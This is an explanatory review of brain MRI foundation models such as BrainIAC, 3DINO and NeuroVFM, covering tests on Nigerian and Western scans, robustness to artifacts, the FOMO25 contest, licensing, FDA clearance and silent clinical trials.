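Public collections of brain scans come mostly from North America and Europe. Mouheb, Mosquera Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Foundation Models Generalize on the African Brain?*, asked whether foundation models work as well on African scans. Their study, from July 2026, covers two tasks, each with an African and a Western collection:

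- **Dementia.** The African collection has T1 scans of 50 Nigerians, 23 with dementia and 27 healthy. The comparison group is 97 people from OASIS-4, a US clinical collection, 50 of them with dementia.
- **Tumor outlines.** BraTS-Africa has 146 cases, 95 of them gliomas. For comparison, Mouheb and colleagues drew 150 cases at random from EGD, a Dutch glioma collection, so that a difference in size couldn't explain a difference in results.

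They adapted BrainIAC to the dementia task with a linear probe on the frozen encoder and, separately, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. For a 768 × 768 table of weights, the correction could be the product of a 768 × 8 table and an 8 × 768 table, so LoRA would train 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, or about 2 percent as many. For outlining, they kept the encoder frozen, trained a UNETR-style decoder, and used only FLAIR scans.

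The dementia scores below are AUCs, and the outlining scores are Dice scores.

| Test | From scratch | BrainIAC | 3DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia, Nigeria, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Dementia, Nigeria, LoRA | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Dementia, US, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Dementia, US, LoRA | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Outlines, Africa, 73 training cases | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
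| Outlines, Netherlands, 75 training cases | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Outlines, Netherlands, 700 training cases | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

BrainIAC did about equally well on African and Western scans. Mouheb and colleagues conclude that the models have no inherent bias against African patients and that the number of labeled scans matters more than where they come from. The Dutch results support the conclusion about numbers, since BrainIAC's score rose from 0.62 to 0.80 with about nine times as many training cases.

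The dementia scores are also among BrainIAC's best in outside tests, perhaps partly because Mouheb and colleagues prepared the scans much as BrainIAC's developers do. But a convolutional network trained from scratch on half of each group did just as well, so pretraining gave almost no advantage on this task.

Pretraining appeared to help with outlining tumors on the African scans, where BrainIAC scored 0.08 higher than a U-Net trained from scratch. That U-Net may have been a weak baseline, though. When Mouheb and colleagues used all four sequences instead of FLAIR alone, its score fell from 0.55 to 0.21 and varied widely between splits, which suggests that its training was unstable. 3DINO, also frozen, clearly outperformed BrainIAC on both small collections. MedSAM2, a model built for outlining, scored 0.86 on the African scans without further training, but it received a box around the tumor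 taken from the correct outline.

#### How much 50 people can show

Mouheb and colleagues randomly split each collection in half five times, trained on one half and tested on the other. They did no significance tests because five splits are too few. A test half of the Nigerian collection has only about 25 people, so by the same approximation as before, the margin of error on an AUC of 0.85 is about 0.16 either way. Averaging the five splits reduces that margin only partly, because they all reuse the same 50 people and any two test halves share about half their members.

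The Nigerian dementia patients also differed substantially in age from the healthy group, but the paper doesn't give the size of the gap. The ages of all 50 people have a standard deviation of 19.9 years. If ages in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a 24-year gap between the average ages would let age alone reach an AUC of 0.86, BrainIAC's best score. The test therefore can't show that BrainIAC detected dementia rather than age.

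Both "African" collections come from Nigeria, so the results may not apply to the rest of the continent. Mouheb and colleagues also trained each model for its task on scans from the same collection they used to test it. The study shows that BrainIAC's features can be useful for Nigerian scans once someone supplies Nigerian labels, but not whether a version trained on American or Dutch labels would work in Nigeria. A hospital there would need to know that before using a finished tool.

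### Scans with artifacts

Another way to test robustness is to spoil good scans on purpose. Wu and colleagues trained small networks on frozen encoders with clean scans, then tested them on scans with three kinds of artifact:

- **Contrast change.** They rescaled the brightness and raised it to a power, called gamma. With a gamma of 2, a voxel at half brightness drops to a quarter, while black and white stay the same.
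- **Gibbs ringing.** Ripples appear beside sharp edges because the scanner has recorded too little fine detail.
- **Bias field.** Brightness drifts gradually across the image.

One task was to classify people in ADNI as healthy, having mild cognitive impairment (MCI) or having Alzheimer's disease. The table gives AUCs averaged over the three groups, with each artifact at its strongest setting.

| Encoder | Clean scans | Contrast change | Gibbs ringing |
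|---|---|---|---|
| BrainDINO | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| BM-MAE | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| BrainMVP | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| BrainIAC | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The contrast change lowered BrainIAC's score by 0.04, the smallest drop. But BrainIAC scored only 0.09 above guessing on clean scans, so it lost almost half of that margin, while BrainDINO lost about a third of its margin.

The strongest contrast change raised BM-MAE's error on brain age from 9.1 to 34.6 years and BrainDINO's from 5.5 to 7.6. BrainIAC's error was already 19.4 years on clean scans, so its robustness on that task hardly matters. For tumor outlines, the bias field made little difference, but strong Gibbs ringing sharply lowered every encoder's score.

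Mielcarz and colleagues tested the features without applying them to a task. They applied seven artifacts, each at five settings, to scans of 95 glioma patients from BraTS-Africa, which produced 13,300 altered scans. They measured whether patients with similar features before the artifacts were added still had similar features afterward. Their measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), is 1 if the pattern of similarities is unchanged and 0 if none of it remains.

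For a single feature, CKA is the squared correlation between the clean and spoiled values. If three patients' values change from 1, 2 and 3 to 11, 12 and 13, CKA is still 1. If they change to 2, 1 and 3 instead, CKA is 0.25.

BrainIAC was the most sensitive to artifacts of the five encoders. Its CKA was low for most artifacts and close to zero for those that imitate faults in the scanner's raw signal, such as Gibbs ringing. 3DINO was the most stable overall. The convolutional network by Kaczmarek and colleagues, which like BrainIAC was trained with SimCLR on brain MRI, was fairly stable under Gibbs ringing, so contrastive training alone doesn't explain BrainIAC's sensitivity.

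This result can be consistent with the small losses in Wu and colleagues' test, because a diagnosis score close to guessing has little room to fall. It can also be consistent with the earlier finding that BrainIAC's features kept a cosine similarity of 0.998 when the contrast changed, if BrainIAC gives nearly the same features to every scan. CKA subtracts the average features first, so it compares only the small differences between patients, and a tiny change can alter them a lot.

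Simulated artifacts may not match real differences between scanners, so a better test is to scan the same people on several machines. According to Luu and Tuchinov, Navarro-González and colleagues did this with 20 people and eight scanners. Encoders trained with information about anatomy or age gave consistent features across the scanners, while self-supervised ones, including BrainIAC, did not.

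### The FOMO25 contest

FOMO25 was a 2025 contest for brain MRI foundation models, held with the medical imaging conference MICCAI. BrainIAC was not among the 19 models that the organizers describe in *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic*. Entries closed at the end of August, about five months before Mass General Brigham announced BrainIAC.

In the contest, teams fine-tuned their models on small sets of labeled scans from India or Boston, and the organizers tested them on scans from Danish hospitals. The scans came from both 1.5T and 3T machines.

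Teams in the Method Track could pretrain only on FOMO60K, a public set of 60,529 scans from 11,187 people, while teams in the Open Track could use any pretraining data. Neither track allowed extra labeled scans for fine-tuning. The organizers ran the teams' finished programs on a secure computer in Copenhagen and gave each team one attempt per task on the test scans.

The table compares the best Method Track entry on each task with networks trained from scratch, either on the same labels as the entrants or on Danish scans. The scores are AUC for infarcts (tissue killed by a blocked artery), Dice for meningioma outlines and mean absolute error for brain age.

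| Task | Labeled scans for entrants | Best entry | From scratch, same labels | From scratch, Danish labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infarct or none | 21 cases, India | 0.789 | 0.579 | 0.684 |
| Meningioma outlines | 23 cases, India | 0.261 | 0.089 | 0.244 |
| Brain age | 200 cases, Boston | 10.96 years | 16.79 years | 13.05 years |

Sixteen of the 19 models ranked above the networks trained from scratch on the same labels, which is good evidence that pretraining helps when labels are few and come from elsewhere. The networks trained on Danish scans had only 80, 25 and 200 labeled cases to learn from, so beating them is a modest achievement. A Danish hospital could build better ones with a large labeled collection.

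The absolute results were also poor. A Dice score of 0.261 means that most of the outline was wrong. The people in the brain-age test had an average age of 49, with a standard deviation of 17 years, compared with an average of 62 in the Boston training set. If the test ages follow a bell curve, always guessing 62 would give an error of about 17 years, roughly the same as the network trained from scratch.

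No pretraining method was best on every task. Masked reconstruction tended to suit outlining, and combinations of reconstruction and contrastive learning tended to suit classification. Larger models and longer pretraining did not reliably improve results. These patterns are tentative because there was only one task of each kind and every team chose its own fine-tuning method.

McGill University submitted the entry whose training was most like BrainIAC's, a convolutional network with 91 million weights trained using SimCLR. It finished eighth of nine in the Open Track, with an AUC of 0.560 for infarcts, a Dice score of 0.015 and a brain-age error of 18.03 years. Its fine-tuning was brief, at 30 minutes for classification, which may explain the poor result as much as SimCLR does.

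### The winning model from Lausanne

A team led from Lausanne University Hospital won the Method Track with a convolutional U-Net of 18.9 million weights, about a fifth of BrainIAC's size. Gordaliza, Banus and colleagues (2026) explain the design in *From 100,000+ images to winning the first brain MRI foundation model challenges*. Two MRI sequences of the same person show the same anatomy with different contrast, so the team divided the model's features into a part for anatomy, shared by all of a person's scans, and a part specific to each sequence.

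During pretraining, the team added a second task to masked reconstruction. They swapped features between two MRI sequences of the same person and trained the network to rebuild the scans from the mixture. This works only if the features that represent anatomy are the same for both sequences. SimCLR, by contrast, tends to push the features of such pairs apart.

The model placed first on brain age, second on infarcts and fourth on meningiomas, and its average rank of 2.3 was the best in the track. It won because it did fairly well on brain age and infarcts, though its Dice score on meningiomas was only 0.095.

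The team finished second in the Open Track, where it estimated brain age with BrainAgeNeXt, an existing network trained on 11,574 scans labeled with age. The error was 6.80 years, far lower than that of any self-supervised entry, so ordinary supervised training can still do better when labels are plentiful, as they are for age. Fine-tuning the network on the 200 Boston scans didn't improve it, so the team kept the original weights and subtracted one constant from all the predictions.

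#### Are transformers the problem?

Gordaliza and colleagues describe their models as ten times smaller than competing transformers. Pretraining took about 36 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 100 to 1,000 processor-hours for transformers. They also won a track of SSL3D, a sister contest, where convolutional networks scored 2.5 percent higher than transformers on outlining and 8 percent higher on classification. They suggest that even 100,000 scans are too few for a transformer, that attention requires too much computation at high resolution, and that transformers are hard to fine-tune. All three points could apply to BrainIAC.

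The contest results don't fully support this account. The size comparison is with a transformer of 300 million weights trained by 3D self-distillation, a method no FOMO25 entrant used. The third- and fourth-placed models in the Method Track were built on Swin transformers, which limit attention to small windows, and had only 22 million and 18 million weights. A plain vision transformer with 500 million weights finished eighth overall but third on infarcts, with an AUC of 0.760.

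3DINO is also a large vision transformer, and it was the best encoder in Luu and Tuchinov's test and the most stable in Mielcarz and colleagues'. It scored 0.72 on unseen collections after pretraining but only 0.50 with random weights, the same as BrainIAC. A transformer can therefore learn features that carry over to new hospitals, and BrainIAC's weakness probably comes more from its pretraining than from its architecture.

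## From research release to hospital use

Researchers can download BrainIAC and build on it, but a hospital can't use it in patient care without a separate agreement.

### What the license allows

BrainIAC's code repository contains the models and the code to train and run them. The third party's copy on Hugging Face includes versions for four of the tasks: brain age, IDH mutation, mild cognitive impairment (MCI) and stroke timing.

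Mass General Brigham's *MGB BrainIAC Research-Only License 2026* (2026) lets people use, copy, change and share the software for non-commercial academic research and education. It defines commercial use to include products sold for a fee and any use in "clinical workflows, decision support systems, or healthcare operations", with no exception for nonprofit hospitals. A hospital would therefore need a written license to show BrainIAC's predictions to its own doctors, even for free. A study that kept the predictions from doctors would look more like research, but "healthcare operations" is vague enough that a hospital would be wise to ask Mass General Brigham first.

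The license also disclaims any warranty that the software is fit for a particular purpose, and any liability for damages.

### Two attempts at reuse

In August 2026, researchers at the company Subtle Medical considered using BrainIAC for something outside its seven tasks, simulating how a brain scan would look with less of the contrast agent gadolinium. Doctors would like to use less of it because of its cost, its risks for patients with poor kidney function, and its buildup in the environment. Few patients have scans at several doses, so researchers train networks to produce the missing images.

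During training, such a network compares its simulated image with a real low-dose scan. A voxel-by-voxel comparison can miss errors in structure, so developers often add a perceptual loss, which penalizes differences between the features that a second, frozen network extracts from each image. The second network is usually VGG16, which was trained on photographs. *Medical Foundation Model Features as Perceptual Loss* tested whether a medical network would do better.

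To choose one, the researchers fitted linear probes to five frozen networks on four tasks. The table gives the AUCs:

| Network | Pretraining images | Knee ligament tear (MRI) | Meniscus tear (MRI) | Breast lesion (ultrasound) | Thyroid nodule (ultrasound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | Radiology images | 0.955 | 0.940 | 0.924 | 0.684 |
| SegVol | CT | 0.908 | 0.839 | 0.875 | 0.722 |
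| ResNet50 | Photographs | 0.889 | 0.865 | 0.910 | 0.752 |
| VGG16 | Photographs | 0.861 | 0.842 | 0.887 | 0.682 |
| BrainIAC | Brain MRI | 0.695 | 0.749 | 0.795 | 0.543 |

BrainIAC came last in all four comparisons, so the researchers used RadImageNet in the simulator and did not test BrainIAC there. Replacing VGG16 with RadImageNet cut the simulator's error by only about 1 percent on 13 test patients, although the sample images showed less leftover contrast.

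This was an odd way to choose a network for brain scans, since none of the test images showed a brain. BrainIAC might have ranked higher on brain MRI, but the result suggests that its features are of little use for other parts of the body.

*RegionFM* (2026) stays closer to BrainIAC's purpose. It applies the frozen encoder separately to each anatomical region of the brain, or to 15 groups of regions, and bases the diagnosis on the results. A doctor could then see which regions led to a prediction, which a single list of 768 features doesn't show. But the method first needs an outline of every region, and the researchers got some of these from FreeSurfer, which took hours per scan in the dementia comparison.

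### Kann's case for clinical use

Kann points to the millions of brain scans that patients have every year. He told Hall that a lot of the data in them is "being left on the table", and that models like BrainIAC will "lower the barrier" to using it because they need fewer labeled cases. In Mass General Brigham's announcement, which also called for further testing, he suggested building BrainIAC into imaging protocols.

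Needing fewer labels for training would be a real saving. But a hospital also needs labels to test a model, and pretraining doesn't reduce that number. Suppose a hospital expects an IDH detector to have a sensitivity of 80 percent and wants to measure it to within 5 percentage points. By the standard formula, it needs

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246 patients with the mutation.

If 21 percent of its glioma patients have the mutation, as in UCSF-PDGM, it has to test about 1,170 patients, nearly twice as many as in the largest collection in the June 2026 benchmark.

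### From features to a usable test

The base model outputs 768 numbers that a doctor can't interpret. A hospital would need a version trained for one task. Its weights and cutoff would need to be fixed before testing begins, so that they can't be adjusted to inflate the results.

The right cutoff depends on how doctors will use the prediction. If they use an IDH prediction to find candidates for a clinical trial, a false positive does little harm, because a tissue test will correct it. For a patient too ill for a biopsy, the same mistake could lead to the wrong treatment.

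The tests of BrainIAC described so far all used stored scans, so the next step is a prospective test on new patients as they arrive. In a silent trial, the software processes each new scan, but doctors don't see its output, so errors can't harm anyone. A further trial would have to show that doctors make better decisions with the software than without it.

Once a tool is in use, the hospital has to keep checking it, because scanners, settings and patients change. One simple check is to count positive results. If the tool normally flags 15 percent of scans and the hospital runs 200 a week, it should expect about 30 positives, with a standard deviation of about 5. A week with 45 would be a good reason to look for a change in the scans.

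Image quality is worth checking separately. Mielcarz and colleagues added ghosting, the faint displaced copies that a patient's movement can cause, to brain tumor scans and ran an outlining program separate from BrainIAC on them. Its outlines matched those from the clean scans with a Dice score of 0.79 at the mildest setting and 0.69 at the strongest.

Neither check shows whether the model's predictions are right. Pathologists determine IDH status for most patients soon after surgery, but the correct answer for survival or MCI may come much later or never.

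### US rules and cleared products

A company that wants to sell diagnostic software in the United States generally needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most AI products take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo process, while the riskiest devices need premarket approval. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, counts 86 AI devices that the FDA authorized in the second quarter of 2026, 84 through 510(k) and two through De Novo.

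AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported in 2026 that the FDA had rejected arguments for a general exemption from 510(k) review for radiology AI. The agency did not accept the broad claim that users can detect performance problems.

Developers may want to retrain the model, which makes updates a particular issue. Since December 2024, FDA guidance has let manufacturers get planned changes to an algorithm authorized in advance, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs. Innolitics counted 12 records that quarter that referred to a plan for such changes. Changes outside the plan may need a new submission.

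The FDA has already cleared products built on foundation models. In December 2024, it cleared an Aidoc tool that flags rib fractures. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* reports that Aidoc later described this as the first clearance derived from its foundation model, CARE. In January 2026, Aidoc announced clearance for a product that looks for urgent findings on abdominal CT. ITN's *FDA Clears Comprehensive Foundation Model AI for Abdomen CT* (2026) counts 11 newly cleared uses and three earlier ones.

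These clearances cover only specific uses of the underlying model. By the same logic, a company that licensed BrainIAC would have to supply evidence for each use it wanted to market.

BrainIAC would also face competition from narrower tools. AuntMinnie's *DeepHealth secures FDA clearance, CE marking for neuro, prostate AI* describes two FDA-cleared brain MRI products that the imaging company RadNet already uses at its outpatient centers. One detects and outlines bright spots in the brain's white matter on FLAIR scans. The other, called Brain Age, outlines structures such as the hippocampus for dementia examinations.

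### Training on a hospital's whole archive

Unlike BrainIAC's developers, a group at the University of Michigan trained its models on its own health system's archive. Public collections contain relatively few brain scans, partly because a head scan can show the patient's face. Such an archive also includes the rare diseases, poor images and unusual settings that curated collections often leave out.

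| Model | Archive | Studies | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prima | Michigan | More than 220,000 MRI | With radiology reports |
| NeuroVFM | Michigan | 566,915 MRI and CT | Latent prediction, no reports |
| Neuro-JEPA | New York University | 428,647 MRI | Latent prediction, no reports |
| Neuro-VL | Michigan | 961,683 MRI and CT | With radiology reports |

*Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data* (2026) introduced Prima. *Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models* (Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues, 2026) then presented NeuroVFM, whose archive holds 5.24 million individual scans. On the same archive, latent prediction outperformed masked reconstruction and contrastive learning, which is the kind of training BrainIAC uses.

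NeuroVFM also needs less scan preparation than BrainIAC. Software standardizes each scan's resolution and brightness and masks the empty background, but doesn't remove the skull or align the brain to a template. Fewer steps can therefore fail in hospital use. Pretraining took less than 1,000 processor-hours, so a group copying the approach will probably find the archive harder to obtain than the computing power.

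Kondepudi and colleagues tested the frozen encoder on 29,239 MRI and 21,054 CT studies from the year after the training period. A language model had extracted 156 diagnoses from the radiologists' reports. The average AUC was 0.925 on MRI and 0.927 on CT. About a third of the test patients also had earlier scans in the training data, but excluding those patients barely changed the results.

DINOv3, trained on photographs, had an AUC only 0.022 below NeuroVFM's. The value of brain scans for pretraining seems to depend on having a great many of them. When NeuroVFM was trained on 5 percent of the archive (about 260,000 scans), its AUC was 0.07 to 0.10 lower than with the full archive. That would put this version below DINOv3, even though it was trained on about eight times as many brain scans as BrainIAC. This may help explain why DINOv3 beat BrainIAC in several of the BrainDINO study's tests.

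The Michigan group also trained an Alzheimer's classifier on ADNI and applied it unchanged to two other collections. It scored 0.935 on AIBL and 0.881 on OASIS-1. The second figure matches the 0.88 reported for BrainIAC on OASIS-1, but the tests aren't equivalent. The NeuroVFM test was harder in that the classifier had no training labels from OASIS-1, but easier in that it left out people with the mildest impairment.

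### A week of live scans

In January 2026, Kondepudi and colleagues ran a silent trial on every head and neck MRI and CT study from one week of routine care at Michigan. They connected NeuroVFM to a language model that wrote a short report on each study. A second language model flagged reports that might describe a critical finding, and clinicians who didn't know where the reports came from decided which flagged cases were urgent.

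Of 1,155 patients, 155 had a critical finding. The process identified 134 of them and missed 21, a sensitivity of 86.5 percent. It also labeled 13 of the other 1,000 patients urgent, so 91 percent of its urgent labels were correct. OpenAI's GPT-5 missed nearly four times as many critical findings in the same process.

NeuroVFM's reports led to no flag for 968 patients, and 21 of them, about one in 46, had a critical finding. That is far too many if nobody else looks at those scans. The misses matter less if the system only moves urgent scans to the front of the queue, because radiologists still read the rest and a missed patient waits about as long as without the system, or somewhat longer.

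This test is much more realistic than any described for BrainIAC, but it covered one week at the hospital system that supplied the training data. NeuroVFM's weights are also limited to non-commercial use, and its developers describe it as a research tool that the FDA has not approved.

### Neuro-VL and written reports

Neuro-VL, which Hollon's group presented in November 2026, learns from scans paired with radiologists' reports. Its encoder's loss resembles SimCLR's, but it matches each scan with the text of its report instead of with another altered copy of the scan. The loss therefore rewards features that correspond to what a radiologist wrote, such as a bleed or a mass. The group then connected the encoder to a language model and trained the combination on 740,000 question-and-answer examples that GPT-5 models had written from the reports.

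The main test had 31,975 questions about the location, appearance and cause of abnormalities, drawn from later Michigan scans and 24 public datasets. Neuro-VL's average score was 15.9 percentage points higher than that of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, and 23.0 points higher than NeuroVFM's. The 23.0-point gap overstates the difference in how well the models read scans, because NeuroVFM can't answer questions. GPT-5.4 had to answer for it using only its written findings, which could omit details needed for the answer. In datasets with outlined lesions, the questions covered only the larger half of the lesions, which makes the test easier than clinical practice.

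When the researchers showed Neuro-VL normal scans but asked about an abnormality in a particular place, it did not report one 97.3 percent of the time, compared with 51.4 percent for GPT-5.4. This matters in hospitals because doctors often order a scan with a diagnosis already in mind.

It is less precise with measurements. Its estimates of tumor size were off by 7 to 9 millimeters on average in each direction, so it can't replace a model that outlines tumors. The tests also used only stored scans. A study of clinicians working with Neuro-VL is under way, and the group plans prospective tests.

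### How the archive models compare with BrainIAC

The Michigan group didn't compare NeuroVFM with BrainIAC, but Huang and colleagues tested both against their own Neuro-JEPA. They fine-tuned BrainIAC but not NeuroVFM, and this should have favored BrainIAC.

NeuroVFM still estimated brain age more accurately than BrainIAC, with an error of 4.36 years against 5.42. It also came closer to Neuro-JEPA on 45 comparisons using scans from Massachusetts General Hospital, which belongs to the hospital system that released BrainIAC. BrainIAC may have had a small advantage over NeuroVFM on six comparisons that tested predictions of survival with glioblastoma, the onset of Parkinson's disease, and progression from mild cognitive impairment to Alzheimer's dementia. On these six, Neuro-JEPA's average lead was 4.5 percent over BrainIAC and 6.6 percent over NeuroVFM, but the confidence intervals overlap widely.

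NeuroVFM's features also changed less than BrainIAC's under most of the artifacts that Mielcarz and colleagues simulated. The exception was the stripes that radio interference can leave across a scan, which changed NeuroVFM's features substantially.

Training on a large archive doesn't guarantee a better model for a particular task. Huang and colleagues also trained a convolutional network from scratch for each task on the public datasets. Neuro-JEPA was the only foundation model to beat these networks on average. BrainIAC and NeuroVFM did not, although NeuroVFM had learned from more than three times as many scans as Neuro-JEPA.
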